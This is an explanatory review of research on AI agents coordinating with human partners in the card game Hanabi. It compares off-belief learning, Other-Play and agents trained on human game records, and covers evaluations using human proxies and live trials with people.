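# Grounded agents, human data and coordination with human partners

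## What does it mean to play from grounded information?

Human-AI coordination is the branch of multi-agent machine learning that studies artificial agents working with people towards a shared goal. Most agents in this field learn by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy until it earns a high score. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible move given what the agent has seen so far. In cooperative games the usual training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play produces teams that score very well among themselves, but it also tends to produce private codes that a human partner does not know.

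Researchers have responded in two ways. Some use records of human games so that the agent learns how people play. Others build agents without them, relying instead on grounded information, which is what a move reveals under the rules alone, regardless of who made it or why. A grounded agent doesn't need a code shared with its partner, so in principle it should be able to play with anyone. Most research comparing the two approaches uses the card game Hanabi, with some work on the board game Diplomacy and on driving.

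### Hanabi and its two scoring rules

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI because it combines full cooperation with hidden information. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing their partner, so players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each color. The team tries to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5.

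On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint identifies every card of one color or rank in the partner's hand, and at least one card must match. Each hint uses one of eight hint tokens, and each discard returns one. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. If the card comes next in its color, it is added to that stack; otherwise, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of three lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. Every card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, although some shuffles make 25 impossible.

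Researchers differ on how to score a game that ends on a third failed play. Under strict scoring, which follows the published rules, the team gets zero, while under partial scoring it keeps the points on the table. The choice can change a study's conclusion. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, computed both scores for 2,040 older games between people and three hand-written agents. A third failed play had ended 57.4% of the games, so the mean was 7.2 under strict scoring and 12.1 under partial scoring. Teams made up entirely of rule-based agents averaged 10.7 under strict scoring and 11.7 under partial scoring. The mixed teams were therefore 3.5 points behind the all-AI teams under strict scoring, but there was no clear difference under partial scoring. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same scoring rule.

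### What one hint reveals

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell each player both the color and the rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play. Good teams therefore have to get more information from a hint than its literal content.

Suppose the green stack stands at 1, Bob can see no other green card, and Alice points to one of his five cards and tells him "this card is green". The grounded information is that this card is green and his other four are not. He cannot see the other nine green cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 would fit on the stack, so the card has a 2/9 chance of being playable, or about 22%. A player who uses only grounded information will normally wait for a hint about the card's rank before playing it.

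Experienced partners may read more into the same hint. If they share the convention that a color hint on a single card means "play it", Bob plays the card at once and the team saves a token. This meaning isn't in the rules. Bob infers it from Alice's choice of this hint over others, so his inference is only as reliable as his understanding of how she chooses hints. Another partner might use color hints to mean "keep this card", and then the team would probably lose a life if Bob played it.

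Conventions can be elaborate. In the finesse, a tactic for three or more players, a player hints at a card that is not yet playable. A teammate who sees the apparent mistake concludes that they must hold the missing card for the hint to make sense, and plays it without having received a hint about it. The team plays two cards using one hint token, provided that everyone reasons the same way.

### Why self-play agents fail with strangers

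*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and four co-authors, isolates the problem in a very small game. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can signal to Bob with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to show him the pet, or leave, which ends the game with 1 point for the team. If she stays, Bob can either guess, which gains the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or leave, which gives the team 0.5 points.

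The highest-scoring plan is a light code, for example "on" for cat and "off" for dog. Using the light loses no points, so the team earns 10 every time. The reverse code earns just as much, and since nothing in the game favours either code, each training run ends up with one by chance. If Alice comes from one run and Bob from another, they still earn 10 when their codes match, but when the codes are opposite, Bob confidently gives the wrong answer and the team loses 10. If both codes are equally common, the average is zero, which is less than the 1 point Alice could have secured by leaving.

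The term for this kind of test is cross-play. If J is a pair's expected score, and A and B are two separately trained teams with a first and a second player each, then

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ].

A large difference between the self-play average and the cross-play average indicates that the agents depend on conventions they invented themselves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

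The same paper introduced the goal of zero-shot coordination, in which independently trained agents play well together at their first meeting. Their designers may agree beforehand on a learning method, but not on a strategy. The paper's method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a partner for whom the colors of the cards are randomly relabeled, so that a code tied to a particular color no longer works. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Some codes still work after relabeling, however, such as one agent's use of a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) also proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Other-Play can have several incompatible optimal solutions, with no consistent way to choose among them.

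### The rule of off-belief learning

Off-belief learning (OBL) removes the accident by fixing how agents interpret the past. The method starts from a base policy, π₀, which in the standard version picks moves at random. It then values every move on two assumptions: that π₀ made all the moves so far, and that all players will follow the new policy, π₁, from the next move on. For a move a by a player who has seen the history h, the value is

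Q(a | h) = Σ_τ P(τ | h, π₀) × [ r(τ, a) + V₁(τ, a) ].

The sum runs over every full course of the game, τ, including hidden cards, that fits what the player has seen. P is the probability of τ if π₀ made the past moves, r is the immediate reward, and V₁ is the expected later reward if everyone then follows π₁. The new policy chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how often it picks a move other than the best one. The assumption that π₀ made the past moves is deliberately false, since the partner did not really play at random. The method is named for this mismatch between the agent's belief and the policy actually in use.

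In the pet game, Bob treats any light signal as if a random Alice had sent it, so cat and dog remain equally likely. A guess is then worth 0 on average, and he prefers to leave for 0.5. If he sees the pet, he guesses correctly. Alice therefore gets 0.5 for a light signal, 1 for leaving, and 5 for showing the pet (10 for the correct guess minus 5 for showing it), so she shows it. Every run reaches the same answer, and the team earns 5 points in both self-play and cross-play, half of what a pair whose light codes happened to match would get.

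The random policy governs only the past, which matters because an Alice who also expected Bob to act at random in the future would see no use in showing him the pet. A random Bob guesses cat, guesses dog or leaves with equal chance, which is worth about 0.17 points on average. Showing him the pet uses up 5 points, so it would yield about −4.8, and Alice would instead take the single point and leave. *Off-Belief Learning* reports this outcome for cognitive hierarchies, an older family of methods in which each player responds to less sophisticated players.

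### What the proofs guarantee

*Off-Belief Learning* proves that for any base policy and any temperature above zero, the rule yields exactly one policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the value of each option depends only on the belief that π₀ fixes, because no future moves remain, and the formula converts these values into a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities determine the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. At a temperature of zero, the choice would again be arbitrary wherever two moves tie for best. The proof also requires players to take turns, because with simultaneous moves each player's best choice could depend on what the other is doing at that moment.

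Two teams that agree on OBL, the base policy and the temperature should arrive at the same agent without exchanging anything else. Other-Play lacks this property, which matters for zero-shot coordination.

Another theorem shows that if the base policy ignores private information, OBL gives an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. Past moves made by such a base policy give no evidence about hidden cards, so the belief contains only what the rules reveal. The resulting policy achieves the best score available to players who infer nothing from why their partner chose a move.

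Hanabi satisfies this condition only approximately. A hint has to match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. If the hand contains two colors and two ranks, four hints are legal, and a random player is more likely to give each one than if ten were legal. The hint is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the hand. The effect appears to be small. In simulations with random hinters, Fukushima and colleagues found that the failure rate of played cards differed from the purely literal prediction by 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points.

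Approximation in training is a more serious concern. No program can sum over every possible course of a Hanabi game during training, so the practical version uses a neural network, the belief model, to propose hidden cards as if π₀ had made the past moves. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, point out that this model suffers from covariate shift, meaning that it is used in situations unlike those it was trained on. The uniqueness proof does not cover the resulting errors, so cross-play between training runs is still needed as a check.

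Even that check is a shortcut, because the runs usually share one program and differ only in their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared eleven variants of Other-Play in another cooperative game, Yokai. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, so the shortcut seems reasonable for Other-Play. They leave open whether it is reasonable for OBL. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a fairly standard algorithm with an unusually strong reward for varied play now has the best cross-play score between seeds in Hanabi, which OBL used to hold.

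### Stacking levels

Purely grounded play misses some available points, as the pet game shows. Repeating OBL can recover some of them. Level 1 starts from the random policy, level 2 starts from the finished level-1 policy, level 3 from the level-2 policy, and so on.

A level-1 Alice tends to give hints that help a partner who takes them literally. A level-2 Bob assumes that Alice plays this way, so if she singles out his green card, he can consider what a level-1 player would have wanted him to know, and may conclude that the card is worth playing. This reasoning brings conventions back, but they are derived from grounded play by a procedure that others can repeat, whereas self-play arrives at them by accident. In theory, the new policy at each step scores no worse in self-play than its base, apart from a loss that vanishes as the temperature approaches zero.

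In practice, the procedure gave different results at higher levels from one run to the next in the pet game. This may be because a level-1 Alice hardly ever uses the light, so level 2 has very little evidence for how to interpret a signal.

### Human clones, proxies and best responses

Behavioral cloning instead learns from people, by treating play as a prediction task. For each position in a set of recorded human games, a neural network receives what the player had seen so far and predicts the player's move. Training reduces the prediction error and produces a human clone. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained one on 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live.

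Clones play poorly in positions that the records do not cover. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained theirs further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the original clone, and offer the resulting agents as test partners. These agents are human proxies, a term for any trained policy, including a plain clone, that takes the place of people in a test. Testing with proxies is cheap and gives repeatable results, but it takes separate evidence to show how far a good score with a proxy carries over to people.

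A clone can also act as a training partner. The designer keeps the clone fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to score as high as possible alongside it. The second agent is called a best response to the clone (BR-BC). Carroll and colleagues used this approach in the cooking game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which also showed that self-play agents failed with people. A best response adapts to the clone it trained with, including the clone's mistakes.

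The guarantees of OBL apply to partners who ran the same algorithm from the same base policy, and people have done neither. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) argues that grounded play still suits human partners, since people who meet as strangers also choose an explicit message over an easier but ambiguous one. However, Bard and colleagues write that even beginners at Hanabi, in their first game, will confidently play a card they can only partly identify, because they assume the hint had a purpose. Neither source reports measurements of this. If Meta AI is right, an agent that has never seen a human game might be enough for play with people. If beginners already read intent into hints, the agent may also need recorded human play, to provide a training partner or a base policy, or to limit the conventions it invents.

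## How well do grounded agents score with imitations of human players?

Most studies of grounded agents use a human clone or another proxy as the test partner, and the choice of partner greatly affects the score. The same version of OBL averaged 16.76 points with its first clone partner in 2021 and 21.04 with a newer kind of proxy in 2025. In the 2025 test, it also outscored an agent trained on a small set of human games.

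### The 2021 test with Clone Bot

*Off-Belief Learning* tested its agents with Clone Bot, a network trained to imitate human players. The training data were 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The researchers shuffled the card colors at random during training, an idea from Other-Play, which raised Clone Bot's average score when paired with itself from 19.93 to 21.01. Clone Bot always makes the move that its network rates as most likely for a person. All the scores below follow the strict rule.

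| Agent (two players) | With itself | With other training runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| k-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) is the self-play method that trained the twelve agents with incompatible private codes in the Other-Play study. These agents score almost nothing with Clone Bot. Other-Play does much better, but its results show that scoring well across training runs doesn't reliably predict scoring well with a clone. After the researchers retrained it on a newer network, it averaged 21.77 in cross-play, almost a point above OBL level 1, but still scored 5 points less than OBL level 1 with Clone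 Bot. Other-Play runs usually settle on rank hints as the signal to play a card, while Clone Bot uses both color and rank hints, depending on the situation.

Level-1 agents score 13.56 points without any conventions. Level 2 adds 2.5 points, and levels 3 and 4 together add only 0.7. The early gain makes sense because a level-2 agent assumes only that its partner makes useful moves and shares useful facts, which is true of almost any competent partner. Level-1 agents know both the color and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. Higher-level agents play more cards on partial information, and they know the color about as often as the rank, much like Clone Bot.

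However, higher levels of OBL do not score better with every unfamiliar partner. The researchers also tested OBL with Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that signals with rank hints, and with Color Bot, an agent that they had rewarded for color hints early in training. OBL's average score with Color Bot rises at every level, from 13.21 to 21.78. With Rank Bot, it peaks at 15.99 on level 2 and falls to 14.46 by level 4. OBL's score with any clone therefore probably depends partly on how similar the clone's hinting style is to OBL's.

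OBL's lead over Other-Play was smaller with three players. The three-player Clone Bot learned from 113,900 games and scored 17.46 when playing with copies of itself. OBL's average score across teams with one clone and teams with two was highest at level 2, at 14.09 points, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play. Levels 3 and 4 scored slightly lower, at 13.96 and 13.88, but the standard errors were nearly half a point, so the differences between these three levels mean little.

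### A stronger version of k-level reasoning

K-level reasoning can score higher with Clone Bot than the 13.03 in the table. In this method, each agent trains as a best response to the agent one level below, starting from a random player. The version in the table trains one level at a time, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, found that this makes each agent adapt too closely to a single fixed partner. When they trained all five levels at once, every agent above the first had a partner that was still changing, and the score rose to 15.86. Another agent, trained as a best response to all the levels with most of the weight on the top ones, reached 16.59.

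The same paper reports 16.00 for OBL level 4, with a clone trained on 208,974 games instead of 240,954. OBL's results vary between papers by about as much as they differ from the best k-level result, so neither method is clearly ahead at the highest levels. The gap is much larger at the first level, where the k-level agent scores 3.70 with Clone Bot, even under the better training schedule, and OBL scores 13.56. The k-level agent scores lower because it is trained to play with a partner who will keep playing at random.

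### Where the points go

OBL level 1 averages 20.92 when paired with itself and Clone Bot averages 21.01 when paired with itself, but they average only 13.56 when paired with each other. Both can play the game, so the drop of about 7 points must come from pairing them.

The most detailed evidence concerns level 4. In their work on off-team learning, Cui and colleagues counted 6,144 games in which OBL and Clone Bot lost all three lives. They attribute only 663 of these losses (10.79%) to OBL, which leaves 5,481 to Clone Bot.

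The test paired five OBL agents with the clone and ran 5,000 games per pairing. If that means 25,000 games in all, about a quarter ended with a score of zero. The overall average was 16.19, so the team would have played quite well in the other games, averaging about 21.5. OBL agents from different training runs averaged 23.66 with one another, about 7.5 points more than with the clone. The games that ended in zero would account for roughly 5 of those points.

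The clone might lose a life because OBL's hint means something else in the human games it learned from, or because the position is unlike anything in those games. The counts don't separate the two causes. The k-level study shows how badly a network can misjudge an unfamiliar position, although its example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The level-5 agent from the older schedule lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with its own training partner and in 19.8% with level-4 agents from other runs. Cui and colleagues found that in more than 90% of these losses, the agent had given the fatal play a positive value and the safe moves, hinting and discarding, negative values.

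Level 1's blind plays may add to the problem. It hints so often that it runs short of tokens, and late in the game it will lose a spare life or two playing cards it knows nothing about, stopping when one life is left. This is reasonable with a careful partner but riskier with a clone, whose failed plays also lose lives. *Off-Belief Learning* describes this behavior but does not measure its effect on scores with Clone Bot, so this explanation is untested.

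### Off-team learning

OBL agents train only with copies of themselves. An unfamiliar partner's moves can lead them to positions they have rarely practiced, where they may play poorly. Cui and colleagues tried to make OBL less brittle by training it on a wider range of positions.

OBL is well suited to this because its fixed way of interpreting past moves lets the training games come from any player. Off-team off-belief learning either uses another policy as the agent's partner or takes complete games that the other policy has played. On the OBL agent's turn, the belief model replaces the real hidden cards with imagined ones, as in ordinary OBL, and the agent learns the value of its move from that imagined position. The agent can therefore get used to positions that arise in an unfamiliar player's games without learning that player's conventions.

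The researchers took 3,200 games generated by Clone Bot and used them for half of the training games of a new OBL agent. The new agent scored an average of 16.64 with Clone Bot, up from 16.19 for the standard version. Lost games fell from 6,144 to 5,239, and those attributed to OBL fell from 663 to 473. The standard error of each average is about 0.2, so the gain of 0.45 could be partly due to chance. The clone still caused most of the lost games, and the method does not change the clone.

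Off-team training helped more with cross-play between OBL agents. The cross-play average of standard OBL peaked at 24.10 on level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With off-team training, which adds games with agents from neighbouring levels, the average kept rising and reached 24.24.

They also applied the idea to the belief model by training it on positions that the next level would reach. In a harder form of Hanabi with only two lives, this raised the level 1 cross-play score from 20.17 to 21.05. The gain was much larger, from 16.71 to 21.15, when they let impossible guesses about the hidden cards affect the training instead of filtering them out. This confirms that the belief model's errors in unfamiliar positions can lower scores considerably. None of these cross-play gains involved human play.

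### How the 2025 challenge built and checked its proxies

Clone Bot's own failures make it an unreliable test partner. Dizdarević and colleagues set out to build a more reliable one for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which gives every entrant the same proxies to play with. Their game records come from hanab.live players who follow the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of techniques that players learn gradually and combine in different ways. These players are strong, with an average score of 23.09 and a median of 24 in the recorded two-player games.

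The two clones trained for two-player Hanabi scored zero in 11.42% and 17.70% of their games with themselves. Each clone became a proxy through further training with copies of itself, under a penalty for drifting that a later section explains. The proxies scored zero in 0.10% and 0.04% of games, and their average scores rose by 3 and 4 points to 22.55 and 22.97. The effect was greater with three players. The clones, trained on 46,525 games, scored zero in 76% and 66% of games, while the proxies built from them averaged 20.88 and 21.21.

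This kind of practice could have replaced human habits with new ones, so the researchers compared the proxies with the records of human play. In human two-player games kept out of training, the proxy's first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time. The original clones did better, by 3 and 8 percentage points. The proxy's four most likely choices included the person's move 95% of the time.

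The proxies also hinted about as often as people. When a hint token was available, people gave a hint on 47% of turns and the two proxies on 45% and 48%. On average, people knew 44% of the color and rank information about the cards they played, compared with 43% and 44% for the proxies. The researchers annotated one game between proxies move by move and found that 88% of moves followed H-Group conventions. They judged that most mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might.

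The proxies usually played well with the original clones, which suggests that they had kept the clones' conventions, although some of these games still collapsed. In a separate experiment, the researchers started from a clone and trained an agent without the penalty. This agent scored well with itself but poorly with that clone, and it predicted only 33% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clone.

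The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Each entrant gets one run of 1,000 games with the two-player proxies and another 1,000 with the three-player proxies. Entrants may also use the 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games that the organisers released. The organisers deliberately kept these numbers small to encourage methods that need little human data.

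### The first leaderboard

These two-player results come from the 2025 paper that introduced the challenge. A later section covers language models. Prediction loss measures how poorly an agent predicts moves in human games it has not seen, so lower is better.

| Agent (two players) | Human games available | Mean | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxies, playing as a team | 101,096 | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |
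| BR-BC, all the data | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |
| OBL level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| BR-BC, released games | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone with regularized practice | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Plain clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The first two rows are for reference and were not part of the competition, because they use the full records. Among the agents that kept to the data limit, OBL came first by 1.63 points. One sentence in the paper ranks BR-BC first, but this is inconsistent with the scores. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent as a best response to a varied population of self-play agents, did far worse than OBL even though its population included 144 saved versions of 36 agents. The "clone with regularized practice"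 was made by applying the proxies' training method to the released games, and with so few games the method did not produce a good partner.

OBL's lead over BR-BC doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Dizdarević and colleagues used the published OBL agent, whose network has a memory for earlier turns, but built their BR-BC agent with a simpler network that has no memory. They trained three BR-BC agents and entered the one with the lowest prediction loss on human games, which may not be the best teammate.

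The table shows that how well an agent predicts human moves can have little to do with how well it plays with the proxies. The plain clone predicts human moves better than any other agent within the data limit but scores 2.12 with the proxies, while BR-BC predicts them very badly and scores 19.41. A good teammate does not have to make the move a person would make, as long as its partner can understand and use the move.

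OBL's success in the challenge is limited to two-player Hanabi, because the researchers did not have a trained three-player OBL agent. In three-player games, the proxies averaged 20.86 as a team. Excluding language models, the best entry within the data limit was the clone with regularized practice, at 14.03, followed by Other-Play at 12.87 and BR-BC at 11.89.

### Why the tests disagree

Research with earlier clones seemed to favour human data by a wide margin, but the comparison was uneven. The best agents trained without human data scored about 16 or 17 with Clone Bot. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a best response to an improved set of human clones, with an added pull towards human moves, and it averaged between 22.99 and 23.34 with those clones. That agent had trained with the same clones it was scored with, while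 OBL had not trained with Clone Bot. Other-Play had a similar advantage with Rank Bot, which came from one of its own training runs. It averaged 22.81 with Rank Bot and 8.55 with Clone Bot.

The challenge is fairer to agents without human data, since no entrant can train with the proxies. That explains why BR-BC lost its advantage, but not why OBL gained more than 4 points. The challenge used OBL's published weights, so the gain must come mostly from the new partners. Other-Play also rose from 8.55 to 13.91, and ordinary self-play rose from 0.83 for SAD to 10.16 for the challenge's version. These agents were newly trained with different algorithms, so the comparison is rough, but the proxies seem to be easier partners in general.

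OBL probably scored higher with the proxies than with Clone Bot because it lost fewer games with them. Clone Bot caused most of the losses in its games with OBL. If those games totalled 25,000, the ones that weren't lost averaged about 21.5, close to the 21.04 that OBL later scored with the proxies. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated zero scores when the proxies played with themselves, and may have done much the same when they played with OBL.

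Another result from Dizdarević and colleagues supports this reading. One of their three-player clones averaged 7.19 when playing with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies, so it had evidently learned a good deal about the game but could not recover when things went wrong. Pairing the same OBL agent with the hanab.live clones before and after their reinforcement learning would test the explanation directly, but the leaderboard includes only the finished proxies.

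The sources of the records may also matter. Board Game Arena and hanab.live have different players, and everyone in the hanab.live records builds on the same documented conventions. OBL might work better with a partner whose conventions are consistent, or the H-Group style might be closer to OBL's own. Neither idea has been tested. The strength of the human players is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, because the hanab.live clones averaged about 19.5 and 19.0 in self-play before reinforcement learning, below Clone Bot's 21.01.

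### How much human data it takes

The amount of human data does not affect OBL, but it determines whether BR-BC scores higher than OBL. The BR-BC agent with less data learned from a clone trained on 1,000 games, because the researchers used the other 858 to choose between training runs. With about a hundred times as many games, BR-BC gained 3.18 points and finished 1.55 ahead of OBL. BR-BC therefore starts to beat OBL somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 games, at least for this method and these proxies, but the researchers tested too few amounts (only two) to narrow that range. In three-player Hanabi, using the full records raised BR-BC's score from 11.89 to 18.80.

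The method matters as much as the number of games. With the same released games, a plain clone scored 2.12, a clone with regularized practice scored 12.76, and a best response to a clone (BR-BC) scored 19.41. The clone used to train BR-BC was a very poor teammate for the proxies but still a useful training partner. A later section covers how BR-BC can fail with other partners.

The test also favored the agent trained on the full records. Its clone learned from the same collection of games as the proxies, so the test measured how well the agent played with partners who shared its conventions. Its lead over OBL could shrink or disappear with people from another community. The lead could also grow if OBL's grounded habits suit real people less well than they suit the proxies.

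### What a proxy score leaves open

Most checks on the proxies used positions that people reached with other people, or that the proxies reached with themselves and related clones. OBL's games reach different positions. When OBL gives a hint that no H-Group player would give, the records contain little evidence of how a person would respond, so the proxy's response depends on how its network generalizes and on what it learned by playing with itself. Accurate predictions in familiar positions cannot show that the proxy responds to such a hint as a person would.

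The proxies might be too forgiving, because reinforcement learning taught them to avoid losing all three lives, and they may recover from an odd hint that would mislead a person. They might also be too rigid, because a proxy's network stays fixed from one game to the next, whereas a person who plays repeatedly with the same agent can learn its habits. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that a proxy can still respond to a partner with different conventions, since it takes the whole history of a game into account.

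The proxies also imitate only a narrow group of experienced players who share the H-Group's written conventions. A good score with them is weak evidence of how well an agent would play with beginners or with people who don't know those conventions. The researchers have not tested the proxies in live play, even within that group. They call direct play with people the ultimate validation and leave it to future experiments, which would compare how people fare with a proxy and with another person.

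## How did people fare with agents trained without human games?

The public could first play with an OBL agent in April 2022, when Meta AI released an online Hanabi demo. Meta AI claimed in its announcement that many Hanabi players found the agent more intuitive than earlier ones, but gave no scores, ratings or number of players. A controlled trial with live partners followed in 2025 and appears to be the only one so far. Participants rated OBL agents highly as teammates, but it's less clear whether they scored more points with them. More recent work, such as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), compares OBL agents with records of human games rather than testing them with live partners.

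### A blind trial of OBL

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) analysed two-player Hanabi games between 241 people and eight agents. Most of the people came from a subject pool at MIT. Participants watched a video about the rules, and the researchers screened out anyone who then got too many questions about the game wrong.

Each person played four games with one agent and four with another. The researchers chose the agents and their order at random, called them only the "first bot" and "second bot", and treated the first game with each agent as practice. Participants received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score. Scores followed the partial rule.

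Three of the agents were OBL agents, from levels 1, 2 and 4. Two others were an Other-Play agent and an Any-Play agent. Any-Play rewards varied play during training. The remaining three were the hand-written programs SmartBot and HolmesBot, and an agent that moved at random. Each person rated two of the agents, which gave each agent about 60 raters.

After each set of games, participants used a seven-point scale to say how much they agreed with statements about the agent. Six of the answers made up a teamwork rating, which covered whether the pair had good teamwork, whether each understood the other's intentions, whether the person trusted the agent and found it predictable, and whether the team would do well in a future game.

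People gave the OBL agents some of the highest ratings. The random agent came last, and Other-Play and Any-Play also did poorly, with Other-Play about level with SmartBot. An earlier study by the same group left open whether people could prefer a learned agent to a hand-written one, and Siu and colleagues conclude that they can.

The researchers had also paired the agents with one another, and these scores would have suggested a different favorite.

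| Agent | With itself | With other runs of the same method | With agents from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Other-Play | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| Random agent | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

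People rated Other-Play and Any-Play low, even though both scored highest with agents from other methods, the test that seems closest to playing with a human stranger. The average in the last column depends on which agents are in the pool, and this pool included several agents related to Other-Play, such as SAD. That may have raised Other-Play's average without improving how people rated it.

The paper's main text doesn't report the average score people got with each agent or rank the three OBL levels. The trial therefore doesn't show that people score higher with OBL than with Other-Play, or that the higher OBL levels, which scored better than level 1 with Clone Bot, are also better partners for people.

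### What the ratings responded to

The points people scored with an agent correlated only weakly with how they rated it (0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation fell to 0.20 when the random agent was excluded, which means score accounts for only about 4% of the remaining variation in ratings.

Siu and colleagues argue that an agent's scores with other agents predict its ratings better than its scores with people do. The evidence for this is thin. Self-play scores correlated with ratings at 0.45 when the random agent was included but at 0.17 without it, which is lower than the correlation for scores with people. The correlation reached 0.23 for scores between training runs, but only the five learned agents have such scores. Each of these measures also has just one value per agent, so having many participants makes the ratings of these eight agents more precise but does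 little to show how well the pattern would hold for other agents.

The participants could also press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". When they pressed it after the agent had played a card, 43% of the time the agent's information already showed that the card would fail. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% of the time that information showed that the discarded card was playable. Apart from the random agent's discards, both kinds of mistake were rare in games between agents, at about 1% of turns or less. People seem to notice a partner's obvious mistakes even when they are rare.

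The researchers suggest that Other-Play and Any-Play may have received low ratings partly because they played cards they should have known would fail, which they did on 1.2% of turns. But OBL levels 2 and 4 did so on 1.0% of turns, and the OBL agents were among the best rated. A difference of 0.2 percentage points seems too small to explain much, although the rates could differ in games with people.

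OBL's safer play doesn't explain its ratings either. Level 1 played cards known to be playable on 13.1% of its turns, more often than any other agent in the trial. Level 4 did so on 10.6%, slightly below Other-Play's 10.9%. People may have found OBL's hints easier to follow, as the theory of grounded play would predict, but none of these measures tests that directly.

### Other-Play with people

Other-Play's first test with people had gone well. In 2020, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, and the researchers told them nothing about either agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent benefited from easier shuffles.

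Under partial scoring, people averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and lost on three. Even so, 45% of its games ended on a third failed play, compared with 85% for the self-play agent. Under strict scoring, the averages would have been at most 13.75 and 3.75.

An agent can score well in cross-play and still do much worse with people. The self-play agent was a stronger version of SAD than the one that scored 2.52 in cross-play. It averaged 20.99 with agents from other training runs that differed only in their random seed, but less than half of that with people.

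Hu and colleagues measured only the score, and each person played each agent once. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues also asked people what they thought of their partners. They compared Other-Play with SmartBot, which uses common human conventions. Twenty-nine adults played a practice game and then three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order of the agents and, as in the later trial, used partial scoring.

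The two agents' scores did not differ significantly. A study of this size could miss a moderate difference, but nothing suggests that Other-Play was the weaker teammate. Of the five people whose total scores differed most between the agents, four scored higher with Other-Play.

Participants still clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt that they and it understood each other better, and considered it the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

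Three people scored 24 points in a game with Other-Play, the highest score anyone reached with it. All three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, including one who had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 less experienced ones did, but the two groups had similar opinions of SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard when a partner's moves don't fit any pattern they know.

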